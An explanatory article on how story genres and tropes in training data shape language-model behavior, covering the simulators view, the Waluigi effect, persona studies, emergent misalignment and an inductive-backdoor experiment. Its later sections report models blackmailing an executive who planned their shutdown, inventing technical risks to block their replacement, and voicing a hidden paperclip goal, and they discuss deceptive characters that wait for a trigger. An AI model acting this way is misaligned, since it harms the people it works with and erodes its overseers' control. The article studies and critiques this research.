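# Narrative and trope-driven behavior in language models

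## Why a text predictor treats a prompt as the start of a story

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, much of which is stories. As a result, a model may continue a prompt with the characters and plot turns that readers expect from the prompt's apparent genre, even when the user wanted a plain answer. "Narrative and trope-driven behavior" is a label for this tendency. A trope is a recurring pattern of character or plot, such as the machine that resists being switched off.

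The idea took its present form in two essays on the online forum LessWrong, "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus (September 2022) and "The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)" by Cleo Nardo (2023). Discussions of them tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a prompt sets a genre, that good characters tend to flip into their opposites (the effect in Nardo's title), and that stories in the training data shape how assistants act. The genre claim comes first because it follows most directly from how the models work.

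### From predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In training, a program runs the model over a large body of text (300 billion tokens for GPT-3), checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token 50% and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

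The penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is true. In Nardo's example, people often answer "Which colour will anger a bull?" with "Red", so a model that predicts "Red" receives a low penalty even though the answer is a misconception.

To generate text, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on all the text so far, including both the user's words and the model's own. Researchers call this conditioning. For example, "Once upon a time" makes a talking wolf more likely to appear, and "In the matter of" makes a judge more likely.

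A model with only this training is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. In *State of GPT*, Andrej Karpathy (2023) told developers that a base model often responds to a question with more questions, since it only completes documents. Users could still get answers from it by making the prompt look like a document in which an answer comes next.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They first continue the next-token training on example dialogues with good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give scores that reproduce the rankings. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. Newer reasoning models, which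 write out long working before they answer, are also rewarded for answers that a program can check. This training produces a fairly stable character, the Assistant. The later "persona selection model" is the view that post-training mostly picks this character out of those the base model could already play, but this is disputed.

### The rule and the characters

Writers on AI risk had long sorted imagined future systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders, and tools. janus argued that a base model is none of these, though its text can depict any of them. "Simulators" compares a base model to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws throughout, but the exam tests the student, not the laws. Similarly, a base model is a rule that extends a text one token at a time. janus calls the rule the simulator and whatever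 the text depicts a simulacrum. One text can hold several simulacra with opposed aims, and any of them can vanish when the scene changes.

A question like "is GPT an agent?" then becomes two questions, one about the simulacrum and one about the simulator. A simulacrum may plan and scheme, but whether the plan works makes no difference to the simulator's objective, according to what janus named the prediction orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, pursuing it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. Human text records people with every sort of aim, most of whom bungle some of the time, and training rewards the model for predicting them as they are, so a better predictor also predicts incompetence more accurately. Base-model training also gives the network no reason to protect its characters,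 because during that training it never writes text whose consequences anyone scores. As janus acknowledges, the thesis assumes that training produced only a predictor, with no goal of its own.

janus remarks that the ambitious villain whose hubris leads to a fatal oversight is a predictable pattern, and adds that accounts of real life contain it too, so fiction need not be its only source. If a prompt sets up such a villain and the model writes out the villain's plan, the fatal oversight gets a high probability, even if the same model could have produced a sound plan under another prompt. The model may make a character fail because failure fits the story, so a bad answer may reflect the character in the text and not the best the model can do.

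janus's "simulator" claim is about the text, which sampling extends using a rule the network supplies. The word has misled people because it suggests that the network holds a small copy of the world and runs it forward to see what an author would type. Critics of the essay point out that some predictions cannot be made by replaying the author's steps. For example, a web page may print a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of some data, and then the data. The page's author had the data first, so retracing the author's steps does not help a predictor that sees the hash first. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the claim about genre, which requires only that a model's probabilities depend on what kind of text the prompt resembles.

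### The arithmetic of flattery

Nardo put the idea in roughly Bayesian form. Let X stand for a process that produces text, such as a reporter filing a story, a bad screenwriter, or Magnus Carlsen playing chess against Queen Elizabeth II. After the prompt, the weight of each process is its prior weight times the probability that it would have produced that prompt, divided by the same product summed over all processes:

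P(X | prompt) = P(X) × P(prompt | X) ÷ Σ P(Y) × P(prompt | Y)

The prior probability of each text-generating process comes from the training data, the network's design and the training method. The model's prediction for the next token is then the average of what each process would write, weighted by that process's probability. Nardo borrows "superposition" and "amplitude" from quantum mechanics, but the math is that of an ordinary mixture of probabilities. In practice, a prompt works by exclusion. It has to be text that would come only from a process that would also go on to do the job.

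Prompt writers often flatter the character who will answer. Nardo's mild example introduces Alice, a smart and honest assistant with an online encyclopaedia, and then has Bob ask her for the capital of France. On the internet, characters introduced this way tend to answer correctly, so the description should help. The absurd example gives Jane "9000 IQ", a computer of unlimited power, and perfect honesty. No truthful narrator would describe anyone that way, so the description is evidence of fiction, and often of bad fiction, in which a supposed genius makes mistakes whenever the plot requires them.

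We can illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of the prior weight is on factual text and 10% is on fiction, and the phrase "9000 IQ" is 100 times more common in fiction.

| Kind of text | Prior | Probability of the phrase | Product | Weight after the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | about 8% |
| Fiction | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | about 92% |

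Suppose, again with invented numbers, that characters answer correctly 95% of the time in factual text and 60% of the time in fiction. Without the phrase, expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. With the phrase, it drops to about 63%. Mild praise can raise accuracy, however. If Alice's description were only twice as common in fiction, and factual characters who fit it answered correctly 99% of the time, the probability of fiction would rise from 10% to 18%, but accuracy would still rise slightly, to 91.9%.

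The argument depends on how much more common the phrase is in fiction and how much worse fictional characters answer questions, and Nardo measured neither. How much worse they answer must also vary with the question, since even a genius in a Hollywood film probably knows the capital of France.

Nardo tries opening the prompt with an assurance that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". The assurance is part of the prompt, so it goes into the formula like any other words. To cancel the "9000 IQ" phrase in the example above, it would have to be a hundred times more common in factual text than in fiction. Such assurances are rare in factual writing and common in tall tales, so adding one may well make matters worse. Nardo cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark that there is no outside-text. A preface or blurb is meant to certify the book from outside, yet readers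 can interpret it like the rest of the text. Post-training can get around this problem in a way that a prompt writer can't, because it changes the network's weights and can teach the model to give some parts of the prompt special authority.

### Does praise change accuracy?

Most praise in real prompts is closer to Alice's than to Jane's. Karpathy advised developers to ask directly for good work, with lines like "Pretend you have IQ 120", because training text contains work of every quality and a model will imitate any of it. If the conditioning account is right, such realistic praise should help a little or do nothing.

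Telling a post-trained model that it is an expert usually doesn't make it less accurate, though there are exceptions. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) told nine such models that they were experts in the subject at hand and tested them on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or did not change significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with and without a prompt casting the model as an instructor who had scored a perfect 180. GPT-5 got 98.6% with the prompt and 98.8% without; Claude Opus 4 got 98.0% and 97.9%. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, but the test could still have shown a loss, and none of the eight models did significantly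 worse overall with the prompt. The prompt also prescribed a method of reasoning, so the test does not isolate the effect of the persona.

The main exception is *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, expert personas cut accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% in the shortest version and to 66.3% in the longest. The same kind of prompt improved tone and format, and a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, an explanation that does not involve fiction. It would also explain why longer personas lowered accuracy more.

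Personas that ought to make a model worse provide better support for conditioning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues varied the character's schooling from none to graduate level and found that each step up improved performance by 0.7 percentage points on average. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order in 51% to 88% of tasks. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, also affected the same models' performance, and the worst of these lowered it by almost 30 points. One could explain this afterwards by saying that some names turn up in less reliable kinds of text, but nobody would have predicted which ones. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that descriptions of the user can also matter, with those that did not fit the question reducing some models' accuracy on biomedical questions by up to 55% of its original level.

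None of these studies tested praise as absurd as Jane's, and all of them used post-trained models, whereas the argument is about a pure predictor. An older paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024), comes closest to testing plain flattery. It tried 60 system messages, some opening with "You are highly intelligent", on grade-school mathematics and found no pattern that held across its three models.

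Battle and Gollapudi's best-known result is probably weak evidence against the idea that fiction lowers accuracy. When they had Llama2-70B search for its own best prompt, the top scorer asked for a course through "turbulence" and began the answer as a Star Trek captain's log. It got 66% on the 50 questions used in the search but only 52% on 50 others, where the model got 60% with no system message. The best hand-written prompt had a similar gap, with 68% on the questions used to pick it and 44% on the rest. With samples this small, much of the Star Trek prompt's success was probably luck.

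### Looking for stories inside the network

Accuracy measures genre only indirectly. A more direct approach is to find the parts of a network that respond to stories, switch them off, and see what the model does worse. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, did this with three base models: GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They scored how story-like a text is, from 1 to 5, by averaging ratings of how prominent its characters are, how clearly its events follow one another, and how vivid its world is. They then ran 13,530 short texts from 18 genres through each model and kept the components whose activity rose with the score (a rank correlation of at least 0.5). These components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text; single neurons; and features, which are patterns that a second network, a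 sparse autoencoder, finds in the model's activity. In Llama, 1,211 features qualified, about 0.1% of the total.

Next, Liu and colleagues switched off each set and measured how much worse the model predicted 394 other texts, which people had rated by hand for how story-like they were. Removing the features hurt prediction more on more story-like texts, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 across the three models. The correlations were 0.65 to 0.84 for neurons and weak for attention heads. Random sets of the same size gave correlations near zero, but they were not matched to the chosen sets for how active they were, so some of the contrast may come from removing more active parts. Some of the chosen features also seem to track little more than punctuation and sentence endings.

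The effect on writing is harder to attribute to other causes. Liu and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on the same topics, and had two other language models rate the results. They left out GPT-2-Small because its writing was too incoherent. Removing the features from Llama lowered the ratings for characters, events and world by 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03 points, while removing features at random changed them by about 0.1 or less. In one example, asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about a rider who swerves away from a car and hits a pothole. With the character-related features removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience, and began listing steps.

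So small base models do contain features that help separate a story from an explanation, as the claim about genre requires. It is much less clear whether the same features make a model say false things. Removing them raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test that pits true answers against popular misconceptions, by 2.5 to 2.8 points more than removing random features did, which is the direction Nardo's argument would suggest. Gemma did 2 points worse on a second test, which measures whether replies stick to the facts supplied, and neither model changed significantly on a third. All three tests compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so they don't show whether either model would write fewer falsehoods in its own answers.

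## The Waluigi effect and the claim that good characters flip into their opposites

According to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, training a language model to have a desirable property P makes it easier to elicit "the exact opposite of property P". Nardo took the name from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful rival of the hero Luigi. In a chatbot, a luigi is the well-behaved character the developer wants, and a waluigi is a character with the opposite traits who may have been speaking the same lines all along.

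To confirm Nardo's claim, someone would have to show that a model is easier to make rude after it has been trained to be polite than it was before. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Waluigi Effect*, uses a weaker definition, which requires only that users can easily prompt a chatbot to switch to the opposite personality. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, support the weaker claim but not Nardo's, since they don't show that training made the rule-breaking easier. One commenter on Nardo's essay thought that training made bad behavior rarer and that people noticed it more when it happened.

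### Three reasons to expect an opposite

Nardo's running example is a chatbot that is supposed to dislike croissants. The prompt is a short dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs, and Bob heartily agrees. The user's question follows, and the model writes Bob's reply. Bob may be sincere, but someone who read this exchange on the first page of a novel might well guess that he lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and is lying to stay out of trouble. A base model conditions on the dialogue in a similar way, so it gives some weight to both the sincere Bob and the lying one.

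Nardo offers three explanations and regards them as one explanation in different words. They don't all support the same conclusion, though.

One argument is that rules tend to appear where people break them. If a forum forbids discussion of pink elephants, a newcomer should expect more of it there than on other forums. A model that has learned this pattern could extend it to new rules, and Alice's insistence would then suggest that Bob has eaten croissants before. This seems right, but it compares forums that have the rule with forums in general, and the rule may still reduce elephant talk on the forum that adopts it. Post-training also differs from a posted rule because it directly lowers the probability of the forbidden text.

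Another explanation is that once a prompt or a round of training has located the luigi, specifying the waluigi should take only a few extra bits. Nardo writes ChatGPT's character as a list of traits with signed numbers, such as polite +0.8, smart +0.3 and racist −0.7. Defining politeness takes a lot of information, but flipping its sign takes very little. Nardo would measure the bits needed to specify a character as −log₂ of its probability. With invented numbers, a character with a prior probability of one in a billion takes about 30 bits. If the reversed character takes only 3 bits once the luigi is in place, its probability at that point is one in eight.

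However, an edit can be short without being likely. "Bob, but he speaks only in rhyme" is also a short edit, but few stories take that turn. Nardo accepts that probability is what matters but had not worked out how it relates to description length. The length of a description also depends on the code used to write it. A trained model already has words for the traits, and one commenter gave a prompt in which "evil" made up between a fifth and a third of the description. On this view, a model that already represents politeness can describe rudeness briefly without politeness training.

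*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) makes a related argument that avoids this problem. The more accurately a model separates good from bad, the more accurately someone with access to its internal activity can push it from one to the other. This is a reason to worry about tampering, but it doesn't imply that a model will reverse itself in ordinary use.

Nardo's remaining explanation is that protagonists imply antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and live modestly, so a viewer can predict someone like Cruella de Vil, who wants fur and money. But Roger and Anita never turn into Cruella, so the pattern is a reason to expect a villain to enter the story rather than the hero to become one. A chatbot flips only if the villain takes over the chatbot's own lines, which requires a story about a traitor or an impostor.

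### Does every long conversation end in a flip?

Nardo also conjectured that waluigis are "attractor states", so a long enough conversation will end in one. Nardo reasoned that a Bob who secretly loves croissants can say anything a Bob who truly hates them would say, so none of those lines rules him out. But a Bob who truly hates croissants would never say he loves them, so a single such statement rules out that version of Bob for good.

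Commenters soon found a gap in this argument. In a toy model, suppose a luigi always writes A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and the model starts with half its weight on each character. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. After n of them, the waluigi's probability is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the chance that the next token is B is half of that. These chances shrink so fast that their sum stays finite. If the whole text stays in the model's context, the probability of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the waluigi's starting weight.

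Real models have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take into account at once. If the window holds ten tokens, the evidence for the luigi stops growing after ten As. The waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1025, so the chance that the next token is a B stays at 1/2050. Nearly half of all runs flip within the first ten tokens. Half of the rest flip within about 1,420 more tokens, and the others all flip eventually.

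Even then, the flip is permanent only if a waluigi who has written one B keeps writing B, as the commenter who proposed the ten-token window assumed. If the waluigi instead keeps choosing at random, it eventually writes ten As in a row, the last B drops out of the window, and the luigi becomes the favorite again. This takes 2,046 tokens on average, about as long as the 2,050 it takes for a B to appear, so the model would spend about half its time in each state.

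The same calculation works for any waluigi. If it slips with probability e per token, and the model remembers k tokens, the risk of a flip at each token after k clean ones is

e(1 − e)ᵏ ÷ (1 + (1 − e)ᵏ)

The table gives the number of further tokens after which half of the remaining runs have flipped.

| Chance of a slip per token | Memory of 10 tokens | Memory of 1,000 tokens | Memory of 100,000 tokens |
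|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,420 | effectively never | effectively never |
| 1 in 100 | 146 | 1.6 million | effectively never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 139,000 | 139,000 | 258,000 |

A long memory almost eliminates waluigis who slip often, because they would have slipped already. A waluigi who rarely slips keeps its weight but takes a long time to slip. For a long memory of k tokens, the most dangerous slip rate is about 1.28/k per token, and even at that rate, half of the runs that haven't yet slipped last another 2.5 × k tokens or so. These figures assume equal starting weights and independent slips, and nobody has measured either in a real model.

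In the comments, Nardo called the original argument "sloppy" and agreed that flips "aren't inevitable", since text can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Another commenter said that when text gets stuck in practice, it is nearly always through this kind of repetition, which an analysis of tropes would not predict.

Nardo's fallback argument was that training has already removed the careless waluigis, and that those remaining are deceptive from the start, each waiting for its own trigger phrase. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because such a character almost never slips before its phrase arrives. Good behavior is therefore no evidence against its presence, however long the model's memory. But the argument then depends on how probable these characters were to begin with, and Nardo gives no estimate.

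The asymmetry is also a matter of degree. Fiction has gruff men who turn out to be kind, villains who reform, and heroes who pose as villains. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight, and that a chatbot playing one would still be deceptive. Stories probably reveal a false friend more often than a false enemy, but the argument depends on how much more often.

### Sydney, and what RLHF rewards

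Nardo's main observational evidence was Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. Nardo wrote that in the published examples the chatbot turned from polite to hostile and never back, as one would expect if waluigis were attractors.

Users chose which conversations to publish, and one in which a chatbot snaps and then calms down is less interesting to share. In the example Nardo singled out, an argument about when an *Avatar* film was showing, the user didn't try to steer the chatbot back. One commenter reported that Bing often returned to stock replies and had to be coaxed into misbehaving again. Another commenter had a chat model narrate the career of an AI called VAUNT, which frequently took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent.

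When a reader described ChatGPT returning to good behavior after a lapse, Nardo asked how the reader knew this was a luigi and not a waluigi pretending again. The reader was about 90% confident that it wasn't pretending, mainly because there was a simple explanation. Nardo's question exposes a weakness in the conjecture, because if good behavior after a lapse counts as more deception, no transcript could show a flip reversing.

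Nardo went further and argued that RLHF may make the problem worse. A deceptive waluigi gives the answers that raters like, so it earns the same reward as the luigi and training doesn't remove it. A commenter's example shows the sense in which this could be true. Suppose a model starts with its weight split equally between a luigi, a waluigi, and Bowser, the series' undisguised villain. If training removes only Bowser, the waluigi's share rises from a third to a half. But so does the luigi's, and the chance of openly bad behavior in the next reply has probably fallen a lot.

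The best reply in the comments was that RLHF doesn't favor waluigis over luigis. It gave the example of a character who behaves perfectly until one day it starts ranting about toaster ovens. Raters would also give this character full marks before the rant, yet nobody worries that RLHF is promoting it. If the rant never occurs during training, the rewards don't distinguish this character from an ordinary luigi, so training doesn't strengthen it relative to one. If the rant does occur, it gets a low score and training weakens the character. The same is true of waluigis, and the more often one misbehaves during training, the more training weakens it.

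Nardo answered by describing a thousand simulacra that watch the badly behaved ones die and learn to hide. Critics objected that training gradually adjusts a single network, so there is no such population. Another commenter proposed a more plausible mechanism, in which a circuit might produce good behavior when some internal signal is positive and bad behavior when it is negative. If the signal is always positive in training, RLHF could strengthen the whole circuit without ever testing the bad behavior. The commenter had found neurons in GPT-2-Small whose activations normally stay on one side of zero but that an unusual prompt can push to the other, but had not found a complete circuit of this kind.

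Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models and those with more RLHF more often expressed a wish not to be shut down, among other worrying traits. These results don't show characters flipping, because the tests mostly asked for a one-word answer about whether the model would say something, with no long conversation in which a flip could occur. A commenter who went through the results noted that RLHF also raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The training aimed for those changes, whereas the Waluigi effect predicts the reverse.

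### A theorem about opposed components

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) later gave the idea a mathematical form. It treats a model as a group of components, each with its own probabilities for what comes next and a weight, with the weights summing to one. The model's output is the product of the components' probabilities, each raised to the power of its component's weight, rescaled to sum to one. Nardo's formula averages the predictions instead.

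Now increase Luigi's weight by δ while allowing the overall output to change by at most ε. Something has to offset Luigi's push. If a single opposed component does so, its weight must rise, to a first approximation, by at least

(δh² − εh) ÷ c

where h is the strength of Luigi's pull on the output and c measures how strongly the opposed component pulls against it.

The limit on change forces this result. Developers who train a model to behave well want its output to change, and once ε reaches δh, the formula no longer requires any increase. Even under a tight limit, the opposed component need not grow if another friendly one shrinks, since moving weight from one polite character to a nearly identical one barely changes the output. Lee and colleagues exclude this case when they conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise, because they assume that the weight Luigi and Waluigi gain comes only from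 neutral components. They also prove that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. They present this as a theoretical baseline and do not identify such components in any real model.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have shown that narrow training can turn a chatbot's whole character bad. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing produced it, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

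Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They put 44 open-ended questions to each model and had another model judge the answers. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but it was only mild when three quarters of the code was insecure. In related work that Wang and colleagues cite, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and still wrote coherently. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, where it appeared late in training, after the model had learned the task.

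To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Liu and colleagues used to find story features. They took the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most and tested whether adding each one to the original model made it misbehave. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original model produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) includes examples from a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction and a real German pilot laughing about bombing raids, so the feature seems to represent a type of character found in both fiction and real life. Several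 of the other nine leading features relate to fiction or sarcasm.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) interpret this as inference about character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious, or at least not a competent and ethical assistant, so training on such code makes malicious characters more probable. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice when the user asks for it, and Marks and colleagues note that training on the same code with such requests does not produce broad misalignment. That difference is hard to explain without some inference of this kind.

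Fine-tuning on harmful data may damage a model's ability to play characters, as well as change which character it plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such data got worse at playing distinct characters. They chose more extreme ratings on questionnaires, and their answers in the same role varied more from one attempt to the next. Reversing the Assistant's traits would not by itself make a model worse at playing other characters in this way.

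None of this directly tests the Waluigi effect, Nardo's claim that training a model on good behavior makes bad behavior easier to elicit, because the training data here showed bad behavior. Several commenters on the original essay proposed testing the claim by trying to elicit bad behavior in the same ways before and after training for good behavior. No published study seems to have done exactly this.

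The nearest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" models, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If safety training makes the opposite character easier to bring out, the safety-trained models should have become misaligned more easily. Safety training made no meaningful difference when the models were fine-tuned on example answers. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Both results are only weak evidence against Nardo's claim, because the helpful-only models had also been through post-training and were mostly well-behaved assistants, and the experiments tested how models responded to bad training rather than to a clever prompt.

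### The Terminator experiment

Betley and colleagues came closer to testing the claim in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), because this time the training data showed good behavior. They fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match the Terminator of the second film, who protects a boy. They then told the model that the year was 1984, when the Terminator of the first film arrives to kill the boy's future mother. The model adopted the first Terminator's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on.

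An ordinary assistant presumably doesn't turn murderous when told that it is 1984, so training on good conduct did make its opposite easier to elicit. Nardo predicted this effect, and the experiment is the best evidence so far that it can happen. But the opposite character was already in the training data. The films contain a good and a bad machine with the same name and face, and the date indicates which one is on screen. Bob has no such croissant-loving double. The experiment therefore fits the view that fine-tuning picks out a known character, along with everything the model has learned about it, at least as well as it fits a general tendency for training on good traits to make their opposites easier to elicit. The Assistant may have more in common with the Terminator than with Bob, since so many stories are about helpful machines that turn on the people they serve.

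## How stories in the training data shape an assistant's conduct

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, put AI models into a story of this kind. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each could read the company's email and send its own. In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

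According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the researchers told the models to promote American industrial competitiveness, a mission the company was about to abandon. They made milder responses look useless by telling the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds. When they removed the threats to both the model and its mission, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Explicit orders, including one not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

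### Was the scenario too much like a thriller?

Almost everything in the scenario matters to its plot. A reader who learns of an affair and a deadline in the opening pages expects someone to exploit the affair before the deadline, and a model conditioned on the same text should give that outcome a high probability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which likens research on AI scheming to attempts to teach apes language, makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that many scheming studies use elaborate fictional scenarios that encourage the bad behavior, and so reveal little about how often models would behave badly in a less contrived setting.

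One of Anthropic's own results seems to answer the objection that Claude misbehaved because it recognized a fiction. When the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the objection were right, one would expect more blackmail in the runs Claude judged to be tests.

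But Claude reached these beliefs during each run; the researchers didn't assign them. Whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail. Characters in a thriller think their situation is real too, so a model that was continuing a thriller might well write the same thing. A model that calls the situation a test is no longer continuing the story, and may also behave better because it expects someone to grade it. Both rates are far below 96%, which suggests that merely raising the question changed the behavior.

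One critic rewrote the blackmail scenario to make it less melodramatic. In the new versions, a company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and most of the staff behaved professionally. Claude used blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but in about half of them it still tried to prevent the switch, for example by inventing technical risks. In its reasoning, Claude often described the change as its own death. The critic then tested one of the new versions without an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and Claude showed no sign of self-preservation in any of 10 runs.

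Deleting the same instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi's round-up of reactions, also quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, as saying that the behavior continued after a line that critics had blamed was removed. So a dramatic plot and an instruction that hints at self-preservation may each be enough to set off the behavior, though ten runs are too few to be sure that it disappears without both.

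An Anthropic researcher agreed that the models were probably continuing what looked like fiction, but didn't think this excused them. The study was meant to show that safety training can fail even when nobody tells a model to misbehave, and it has failed if a model blackmails people whenever its situation resembles a story. This seems right, but it is a narrower claim than the headlines made. The researchers also wanted a vivid result. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the exercise was for policymakers and needed results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

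### Paperclips

Marks and colleagues give an example of model behavior that fairly clearly comes from stories in the training data. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned to keep this goal hidden while being helpful.

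An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal, so the model probably learned it from such writing. The completion suggests that when a text calls for an AI with a secret, the model supplies a familiar one. It is not evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the text's opening words already presuppose one.

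### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario it had an email account and could act alone.

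One hypothesis is that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It would then treat the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and do what an AI in that story would be expected to do. This hypothesis combines the claim that prompts set a genre with the claim that stories in the training data shape how assistants act.

In a scenario that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model behaves worse when it departs from the character that safety training shaped. The result would also make sense if training had simply tied good behavior to the name "Claude", with no story involved.

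The researchers then tried to change what the model expects of AIs by training a base model on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories. In these stories, an AI acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, resembles pretraining because the model learns from whole documents rather than example chats. They next used the same kind of ordinary chats to train both this model and a comparison model that had not been trained on the stories. The story-trained model misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were clearly fictional and didn't target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

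Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the training documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries or coped with self-criticism.

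Training on stories can improve an assistant's conduct, but that doesn't show that other stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Anthropic did not test the cause directly, which would have required removing the science fiction from Claude's pretraining data and training the model again.

Anthropic's public statement was nonetheless more confident than the research. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers essays and forum posts as well as fiction. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) mentions only stories, though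 the article calls the explanation plausible and leaves open whether it is complete.

Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They believe the characters' psychological health helps, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

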